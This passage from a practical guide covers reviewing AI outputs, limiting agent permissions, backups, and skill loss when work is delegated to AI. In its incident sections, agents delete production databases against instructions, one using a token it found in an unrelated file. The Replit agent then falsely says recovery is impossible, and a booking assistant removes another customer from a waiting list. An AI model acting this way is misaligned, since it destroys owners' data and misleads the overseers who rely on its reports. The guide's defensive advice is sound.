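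Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions either. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and to submit this evidence for public approval. His case for requiring evidence is persuasive, and a private firm can apply the same standard to itself. Until it has measured how many serious errors its reviewers catch, it should assume they catch only about a third.

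Elish's criticism is harder to answer, because a signature makes it easy to blame the person who signed. Organisations should at least record how many items each reviewer had to check and how long they had. If a manager gives a doctor 200 drafts to approve in an hour and the doctor misses a dangerous one, the manager is mainly responsible.

### Which remedies work

**Judging before seeing the AI system's answer** has some of the best experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it alongside two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI system did, but people liked them less.

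Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer beforehand agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, so the method is attractive when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

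Arguments for the opposite answer have a similar effect. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Participants who first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but no better overall.

Reviewers need to see the original source beside the claim, because an AI system's explanation can be as wrong as its answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that people checked facts faster with a model's explanations than with passages from a search engine, and about as accurately on average. But they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

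Telling reviewers to look things up may not be enough. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. It's better to show reviewers the exact line of the contract or test result that should support the claim. For errors that depend on a rule, the screen should also show a specific question, such as "Does this figure cover the whole company?" This hasn't been tested, but it addresses the kind of error that Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed.

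Planting known errors in drafts may help reviewers catch real ones. Airport security software does something similar, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the officer whether she caught them. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Reading drafts is a different task, so the benefit may not carry over.

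Planting errors lets an organisation measure its reviewers' detection rate, even if it doesn't make them more attentive. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, and the true rate is probably between 63% and 84%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions, because a reviewer who catches every misspelled medicine may still not notice that a question is missing from a draft.

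**Limiting volume** is supported more by common sense than by trials. US federal rules already limit laboratory staff who screen cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours. The easiest way to reduce the load is to stop producing unnecessary drafts. In the New York study, the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

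Reviewers should have the time and power to refuse AI outputs, though the evidence for this is only indirect. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people reject fewer outputs when each rejection creates work for them, and a reviewer whose boss complains about every delay has the same incentive to approve. Refusing should therefore be as easy as approving, and nobody should have a target for how many outputs they approve.

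### A review procedure for patient messages

The example procedure below applies these remedies at a clinic that wants to use AI to draft its replies to patients. Nobody has tested them all together, and the numbers are only starting points.

1. A nurse sorts the incoming messages. Anything that might be urgent goes straight to a clinician without a draft, and messages that need no reply don't get one either.
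2. The doctor reads the patient's message while the draft is still hidden. She notes the main concern, the worst plausible explanation and anything she needs to ask.
3. The draft appears next to the patient's current medicines, allergies and recent test results. Each medical claim links to the line in the file or the guideline that supports it.
4. She first looks for the points in her note that are missing from the draft. Then she checks every medicine, dose, date and instruction against the file.
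5. She sends the reply, edits it or discards it. Discarding takes one click and opens a blank reply, and she doesn't have to give a reason.
6. She reviews no more than 15 drafts in an hour set aside for this work. If more messages arrive, another doctor takes them or the patients wait longer, and the clinic doesn't shorten the checks.
7. About one draft in 50 answers a message from a fictional patient and contains a planted error. The doctors know that this happens but not which drafts are tests. The software never sends these replies, and it tells the doctor immediately whether she caught the error.
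8. Each month, someone who didn't write the replies checks a random sample of those sent, both with and without AI drafts, against the patients' files. The clinic compares the two error rates and uses any new kind of mistake as a planted error the following month.

Suppose the clinic sends 500 replies a week from AI drafts, and 4% of the drafts contain a serious error. If the doctors catch three quarters of these errors, about five faulty replies reach patients each week. If they catch a third, about 13 do. If the planted errors or the monthly sample shows that more serious errors reach patients with AI drafts than when doctors write their own replies, the clinic should stop using drafts for the kinds of message where those errors occur.

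## Permissions, backups and undoing an AI system's actions

Reviewers miss some errors, and an agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Its permissions determine what it can destroy, and how much the owner can recover depends on the delays and backups already in place.

### How PocketOS lost its database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

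The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (roughly, a hard disk on Railway's servers), although nobody had asked it to delete anything. A forced stop at this point would have prevented the loss, and ordinary software could have triggered one because a failed login is easy to detect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to set up agents to stop and call in a person when a situation is uncertain.

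To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that, according to Crane, had nothing to do with its task. If PocketOS had kept its tokens where the agent couldn't read them, the agent could not have deleted the volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. He and Railway disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's process made it easy to pick the broadest. Abdelwahab seems to be right that narrower tokens existed. But PocketOS needed one that could only change web addresses, and most of these limits control where a token works, not what it can do there. A token created to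 manage the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database.

The agent then sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway carried it out immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds. Someone deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent directly by programs had no such delay. Either the same delay for programs or an approval request to Crane's phone would have saved the database.

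Finally, deleting the volume also seemed to delete its backups. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. A copy made the previous night and stored in an account with a different login would have limited the loss to a day's work.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

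### What PocketOS recovered

Railway recovered Crane's data that weekend or shortly afterwards, but his post went viral while he still believed that three months of data might be permanently lost, and some accounts leave out the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, records "significant data loss". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows a post from Crane about it dated 27 April, though the difference may be due to time zones.

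Recovering PocketOS's data took about two days, mostly spent waiting for someone who could help. Crane wrote that he had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Both men say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch with each other.

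Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked this, but it is credible because Crane had good reason to complain if records were still missing. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the delete command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the data.

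Railway also confirms that the agent found the token on a PocketOS computer, that the token covered the whole account, and that the deletion was immediate. Other details come only from Crane, including what the token was for and the safety rules he says the agent had been given. He published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that the confession is generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume.

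### The Replit deletion

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier at Replit, a service that lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered the agent not to change anything during a freeze. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also had a file of standing instructions not to make changes without explicit permission.

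The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier state would not work. Both claims were false. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the database had come back from a backup. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that rollbacks include database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

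At both companies, the first news about recovery was too pessimistic. Lemkin heard it from the agent, and Crane had reason to believe the backups were gone because Railway's screens no longer showed them. After a deletion, the owner should stop the agent, read the supplier's recovery instructions and contact its support team immediately. It helps to ask specifically about disaster backups, which customers can't normally see.

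### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

A language model receives an instruction as text, along with the rest of its input. The instruction makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but other text in the input, such as an error message the agent is trying to resolve, can weaken that effect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass even their highest-level instructions to reach a goal. An outsider can also plant text in an email or web page that the agent treats as a new instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

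A permission works differently because ordinary software enforces it. If the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete a database, the database rejects the command no matter how the agent words it or what the agent has read.

An agent that nearly always follows a rule will eventually break it. Suppose that ten times a day, breaking a rule would get an agent past an obstacle, and each time there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does so. Over 200 working days, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

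Written rules are still worth having. In the tests by Mao and colleagues described earlier, a written rule prevented most of the damage. Software that blocked the same actions did only slightly better, probably because the agent could lift the block by citing its own evidence. A block is much stronger if the agent can't lift it.

Replit has since switched from instructions to permissions to restrict its agent. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't change the live database. It works on a separate development database and accesses live data through a read-only copy.

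The agent's changes can still reach live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live database too. Replit therefore flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user to approve them, but a user who clicks through the warning can still lose the column. Whenever a supplier says its agent can't touch live data, it's worth looking for similar indirect routes.

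### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access that its task requires. The joinery firm's agent, which looks for overdue invoices and writes reminders, needs to read the invoices and the bank statement, and to save drafts in one email folder. It doesn't need to delete emails, change customers' bank details or make payments.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that was given access to a company's finances, emails and contracts for convenience during setup. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments, and only the trusted agent's activity appears in the log. The centre and its partners recommend limiting access by resource, operation and time, and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done. They also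 advise giving each agent its own identity and preventing it from changing its own permissions.

These limits only work if the agent can't reach any other keys. An agent with few permissions will be denied access more often, and the PocketOS agent reacted to a login problem by finding a key with more permissions. Before starting an agent, someone should search the files it can read for passwords and tokens, and move any they find to a password manager the agent can't open. Running the agent on a separate computer or user account that contains only the files for its job is safer still.

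For each remaining key, the firm should identify the most harmful command it allows. If that command is "delete all our customers", the firm should replace the key with one that has fewer permissions. A cap on the number of actions also helps. If the joinery firm normally sends five reminders a day, its email system could stop the agent after ten, so that a mistake in the customer list can't result in reminders to all 300 customers.

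### Separate systems and trial runs

PocketOS had separate test and live systems, but one token gave access to both. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Separation protects the live data only if the test system's login doesn't work on the live system. Abdelwahab observes that agents often can't tell which system a business depends on, so putting "test" in a system's name is not enough. A quick check is to try reading a harmless live record with the agent's login. If that works, the systems aren't fully separate.

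A trial run, also called a dry run, shows what a command would do without doing it. Suppose the joinery firm's owner asks an agent to remove duplicate customers. In the trial run, the accounting software lists the records it would delete. If she expects about ten and the list has 140, she knows something is wrong before the software deletes anything. The list has to come from the software that will do the deleting, because the agent's summary could be wrong. After she approves the list, the software should delete exactly those records and not let the agent search for duplicates again.

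The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend increasing an agent's access in stages. The joinery firm could let its agent read the ledger for a month, then propose changes for another month, and only then make changes that the bookkeeper can reverse. If the agent made a serious mistake, the firm would move it back a stage.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted item but keeps it for a set time. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs as well as those made on its website, and it also delays the deletion of backups. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days.

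The delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody checks the system. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. At a firm that closes for the weekend, a 48-hour delay would have run out before anyone returned on Monday. Seven days covers a weekend but not a two-week summer break. The system should also notify a person as soon as something important is deleted, and the agent should not have permission to empty the bin or shorten the delay.

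Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites data, because nothing has been deleted. If the agent sets every customer's balance to zero, the accounts all still exist, but restoring the balances requires a backup or a record of the old values.

### Approval of irreversible commands

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise requiring a person's approval before an agent takes any action that has a large effect or is hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges a command may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

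The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. Many programs ask the user to type "DELETE" to confirm, but an agent that can type commands can type that too. Crane suggests confirmation by text message or email, but email only works if the agent can't access the inbox.

The request should show what the command will destroy in terms the approver can check, such as "Delete live database, 48,000 bookings, last used one minute ago, newest outside backup three months old". Ordinary software should supply these facts. Crane would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion if he had seen a message like this, but he could have learned very little from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?"

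People who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them, so an organisation should require approval only for actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's study of agents, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would need approval about four times a day, which one person can manage.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

Someone who wants to undo an agent's work first has to find out what it did. The agent's own account isn't reliable enough, as Lemkin found, so the systems it works in should log its actions.

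The agent should not be able to change this log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that is asked by an employee to install a security update and "clean up" the logs of the firewall, which controls traffic into the network. The agent's permissions allow this, so it deletes the logs, along with any evidence of an attack. The centre and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent agency, adds that organisations should have a way to interrupt an agent while it is running.

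A useful log records the time, the login, the command, the affected record and the old and new values. If an agent wrongly changes 40 payment terms on a Tuesday morning, the bookkeeper can filter the log for that login and restore the 40 old values. If the log didn't include the old values, she would have to restore Monday night's backup, which would also erase everyone else's work from Tuesday. An agent should never share a person's login, because nobody could then tell its changes from that person's.

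### Backups from the ground up

A backup is a separate copy used to restore lost or damaged data. A common rule of thumb is to keep three copies of anything important, including the original, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place.

The joinery firm could keep its original ledger in an online accounting service, a second copy on a disk in the office and a third in a storage account with another company. With three copies, the firm still has a backup if one fails. Using two kinds of storage protects it from a fault that affects only one kind, and a copy kept outside the office survives a fire or burglary there.

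The distant copy also protects against trouble with a supplier. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes such a case. Google deleted the data of a $124 billion Australian fund despite storing it in more than one region, and the fund would have lost everything it kept there without a backup at another company. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A customer whose only backups were at Railway would have had to wait for it to come back online.

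Agents make a fourth rule necessary: at least one copy must be out of reach of the agent's credentials. Three copies in three places don't protect your data if one login can delete them all. A synchronised folder, such as Dropbox or OneDrive, is not enough by itself because it copies deletions and bad edits to every device within seconds.

The simplest way to keep a copy out of reach is to unplug the disk. For automatic backups, the firm can use a separate account whose password isn't on any computer the agent uses. That account should log in to the accounting service with read-only access and fetch a copy each night. If the agent's computer sent the copies instead, it would need a key to the backup account, and the agent might find that key. Some storage services can lock a copy so that nobody, including the owner, can delete it before a chosen date.

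Nobody knows whether a backup works until someone has restored it. It may be incomplete or months old, or the only person with the password may have left. To test it, someone who did not set it up should restore it to an empty folder or test system, using only the written instructions. They should check the date of the newest entry, compare the number of invoices and the total balance with figures the firm noted when it made the backup, open a few files and write down how long it all took. A test every three months, and after any change of system, is reasonable for a small firm. If PocketOS had tried to restore a copy from outside Railway in early April, it would have learned in time that the copy was months old.

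In a real emergency, the firm should save a copy of the damaged data before restoring anything, because that data may contain the only record of the day's work. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, restoring a backup on Replit doesn't delete the current data, but users need help from support to get it back.

### How much to lose and how long to wait

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agents doesn't include a backup schedule, so each organisation has to set its own. The schedule depends on how much recent work the organisation can tolerate losing (the recovery point objective) and how long it can manage without its data (the recovery time objective).

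Suppose the joinery firm makes four ledger entries an hour in an eight-hour day, and each takes five minutes to re-enter. With a nightly backup, it can lose at most a day's 32 entries, or two hours and 40 minutes' work. With a weekly backup, it can lose 160 entries, or more than 13 hours' work. Hourly backups reduce the maximum loss to four entries, or 20 minutes' work. For this firm, a nightly backup is probably enough. A rental company that takes bookings all day would need a backup every few minutes, because it can't re-enter a booking if it has no record of the customer.

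Recovery often takes longer than people expect, because copying the data is only part of it. Say the firm has 200 gigabytes of accounts, drawings and photographs. Someone takes an hour to notice the loss and stop the agent, and another half an hour to find the instructions and password. Downloading the backup at 100 megabits per second takes about four and a half hours, and checking it takes another hour. The firm is without its data for about seven hours. If it can tolerate only four, it should restore from the disk in the office instead. Copying from the disk would take roughly half an hour, reducing the total to about three hours.

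Crane's customers couldn't wait one night, because renters were coming for their cars in the morning. When work is this urgent, a simple fallback is as important as a fast restore. If PocketOS had emailed each rental firm a list of the next day's bookings every afternoon, most of the firms could have handed over cars on Saturday without the database.

### Why silent corruption needs older copies

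People usually notice a deletion quickly, so they need a recent copy. When an AI system rewrites a file and changes an unrelated figure, the error may go unnoticed for months. By then, recent copies contain the same error and can't be used to correct it.

Suppose a joinery firm's AI agent mistakenly changes a customer's balance from €1,950 to €1,590 on 1 March, and the customer's accountant finds the error on 15 April, 45 days later. The firm makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days, so its oldest copy is from 16 March and every copy contains the wrong balance. Backing up every hour or in ten places would only produce more copies of the error. The firm needs to keep some copies for longer than it takes to find errors.

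The firm could save money by keeping nightly copies for 30 days and only the last copy of each month for 18 months, which makes 48 copies instead of nearly 550. It would still have the copy from 28 February, which shows the correct balance. Eighteen months is a sensible starting point if the slowest check is the annual accounts, because an accountant working in March may be the first to notice a mistake from January of the previous year. Old copies also contain personal data, so the firm has to follow any legal limits on how long it may keep them.

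The bookkeeper should restore the February copy to a separate place, compare it with the current ledger and repair only what is wrong, because restoring the whole ledger would erase six weeks of correct entries. This doesn't work for an invoice that the firm entered on 5 March and an agent altered on 10 March, because the February copy doesn't contain it and the nightly copies from those days are gone. She would need the log of old values or the original invoice, which is another reason to keep original documents where the agent can't change them.

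The table shows which protection works for which kind of damage.

| What happens | Delayed deletion | Last night's backup | Month-end backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the ledger and someone notices the same day | Restores everything | Restores all but today's work | Restore it only up to the end of last month |
| An agent deletes the ledger and every copy it can reach | Works if it covers the backups too | Works if the agent's login can't reach it | Work if the agent's login can't reach them |
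| A balance changes and someone notices after 45 days | Doesn't help | Contains the error | Contain the right balance if one predates the change |
| A supplier closes the account | Doesn't help | Works if it is with another company | Work if they are with another company |

### For one person with a laptop and a cloud account

Someone working alone can set up most of this protection in an afternoon with an external disk and a second storage account. Suppose a freelance translator wants an agent to organise her invoices and contracts.

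She creates a new user account on her laptop for the agent, without administrator rights, and copies only the files for this job into it. She doesn't log in to her email, bank or main cloud storage in that account, or save any passwords in its browser. She sets the agent to ask before it deletes, sends or pays for anything, and turns off any option that approves such actions automatically. When the agent finishes, she checks the results and copies the files she wants to her own account.

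Once a week, she backs up her files to the external disk and then unplugs it. Her second storage account, which is with a different company and has its own password, copies her files every night and keeps older versions. On the first of each month, she saves a dated copy of her accounts and contracts in a folder there and keeps it for 18 months. Every three months, she restores one folder from each place and opens a few files, which takes about ten minutes.

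If something goes wrong, she stops the agent and disconnects the laptop from the internet so that no more changes spread. She doesn't ask the agent to repair the damage, and she doesn't rely on its answers about recovery. From another device, she changes the passwords and cancels any tokens the agent could have used, then checks the storage company's bin and version history before restoring a backup.

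The translator's backups can't undo what an agent does in other people's systems. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant got around the booking system's time limit and took another customer off a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. The agency advises individuals to review and approve what agents do, especially when other people or outside services are involved. The translator could let an agent find a free appointment, but she should make the booking herself.

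## Keeping the skill to work without AI

A firm can restore its ledger from a backup, but someone still has to know how to keep the ledger. People who delegate a task to an AI system get less practice at it, and they may do it badly when the system is unavailable or gets a case wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains the problem, mainly using industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a person watched. An experienced operator can bring such a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Once the controls do this work, the experienced operator stops practising and gradually becomes a beginner again. But the operator still has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

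Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argues that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

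The joinery firm could have the same problem. Suppose an AI system prices all the ordinary doors and shelves, and the firm's estimator prices only the jobs it can't handle, such as a curved staircase in a historic house. She used to price 200 ordinary jobs a year, which taught her how long oak takes to cut and how much of it is wasted. Without that practice, her staircase estimates will probably become less accurate. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

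### Fading, never learning, and having nobody left

An expert's skill can fade because she rarely uses it. This is the easiest loss to reverse, since people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising and relearning lists of syllables. A bookkeeper who hasn't reconciled an account for a year probably needs a few days or weeks of practice rather than another course.

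A beginner who always works with AI may never learn the skill. Learning it from scratch later takes at least as long as learning it at the start, and may take longer because by then she may have a senior job in which nobody gives her simple cases or corrects her work.

An organisation can also lose the last employee who has the skill. It then has to hire a replacement or train one without a teacher, and hiring is difficult if its competitors have also stopped training people. Bainbridge predicted this problem in the plants of her day, where operators had learned to run the process by hand before the automatic controls arrived. Later generations would not have that experience.

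A firm can work out when it has to start training someone. If the joinery firm's estimator retires in five years and learning to price a hotel refit takes three, a trainee has to start within two years. If the firm waits until she leaves, it will go three years without anyone who can price a refit, and it will have nobody to teach the trainee.

### The colonoscopy studies

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

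*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

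This is a worrying result, but the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but couldn't adjust for every difference between patients and had no record of how long each examination took. The drop was also largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, as one would expect if that high rate had been partly luck.

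Another result in the study also suggests that the patients may have changed. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they had AI. That is lower than their rate before they had any AI, although the gap could be due to chance. Loss of skill could explain the lower rate only if the software failed to make up for the loss. A change in the patients would explain why the rates with and without AI were both low. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

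In a letter replying to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus less on watching every frame and more on reaching hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on, as if they were waiting for its markers. The Polish researchers answered that they meant their study to generate a hypothesis, and called for proper trials.

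A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether a loss of skill lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

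| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average.

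The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without, so a habit of waiting for the markers could have carried over from one day to the next. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI completely, and their later examinations took place on average four to six months after those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That is plausible, but their study didn't test the doctors without AI during the period when they were using it, so we don't know whether they had lost any skill. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, and people who hardly rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it.

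A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the software, and the doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets the same data less favourably. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, perhaps because the AI's markers drew their attention to trivial growths.

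So far, one Polish study has reported a decline and two other studies have found none. Sánchez also classes the Polish result as a signal that still needs confirmation. These findings are a good reason for hospitals to record detection rates with and without AI separately, which takes few resources, but not a good reason to take AI away from doctors.

### Telling a bad day from a lost skill

People often do worse on the day they lose a tool, but that alone doesn't show they have lost a skill. They may have stopped preparing for the task, or still be looking for prompts the tool used to give. A driver whose satnav fails halfway through a journey will do badly even if she reads maps well, because she hasn't been keeping track of where she is.

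Testing a person twice can separate these explanations, once as soon as the tool is gone and again after a few weeks of ordinary work without it. If her second result is back to the old level, she had a habit to break or was a little rusty. If it is still poor, she needs training. Measuring how much skill she has lost also requires a result from before the tool arrived, so a firm should test its staff before introducing AI.

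### Beginners who learn with AI

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together randomised trials on beginners, some of which found clear harm.

The most informative study is a trial by Bastani et al. (2025) with about 1,000 secondary-school students learning mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and their exam results were not detectably worse. Both groups used the same model, so the difference in their exam results must come from how it helped them.

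Working adults have the same difficulty. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made program parts. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish the work significantly faster. In trials by Liu et al. (2026) with 1,222 participants, AI help improved results at first but worsened them after it was removed, mostly among people who had asked for solutions. The loss can last for weeks. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions while studying scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

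Other trials found that using AI made people better at working without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision and without AI. Those who had studied with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked the assistant for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it write text for them lost theirs. In Kumar et al. (2026), 968 participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system commented on their attempts. They improved by almost a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect.

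This is probably because effort is part of learning. Knowledge lasts largely because people recall rules, make mistakes and find them, even though these steps feel like obstacles. An AI system that comments on a person's attempt leaves most of this effort in place, while one that supplies the answer removes it. But more effort isn't always better. In a trial with 329 students, Alsaiari et al. (2026) found that students were about three times as likely to revise their work after specific feedback as after prompts that only asked them to reflect.

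Fan warns against drawing strong conclusions from these trials. In several of them, participants chose whether to ask for explanations or solutions, and more motivated people may have chosen explanations. The trials are also small and mostly involve students, so they can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a workforce.

A larger but weaker study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, but there was no such pattern among those who had qualified for the top international competitions. Perhaps people with solid foundations use AI to learn more, or perhaps the competitions select people who would improve anyway. The Norwegian trial fits the first explanation because its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies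 before they used AI, and they did no worse afterwards.

Employers most need to know that a trainee's finished work is weak evidence of what she has learned. The students in Bastani's study looked much more capable while they had the chatbot. A manager who judges an apprentice estimator by her AI-assisted quotations could overestimate her skill for years.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills to reliable tools and are better off for it. Hardly anyone can extract a square root by hand or use a slide rule, and this hasn't made bridges less safe. Preserving such skills takes time from more useful ones. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots in this respect.

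Language models are only partly comparable to calculators. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to a correctly typed sum, and a replacement costs a few euros. Language models make plausible mistakes, and a supplier can have an outage or withdraw a model.

Losing a skill matters if someone will need it again, either because the tool can fail at a bad moment or because a person has to judge its output. The longer the skill takes to rebuild, the earlier the organisation has to act. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless, and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack the satellites. The navy had time to do this in peacetime, but a ship's crew that first needed the skill in the middle of a war would not.

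In office work, the more common reason to keep a skill is to judge the AI's output, because most delegated tasks with serious consequences need a human check. The checker doesn't have to keep the whole skill. Someone who reviews AI translations of contracts must understand both languages and the law, but she doesn't need to type quickly. The table applies these questions to a few skills, with rough estimates of the time needed to rebuild them.

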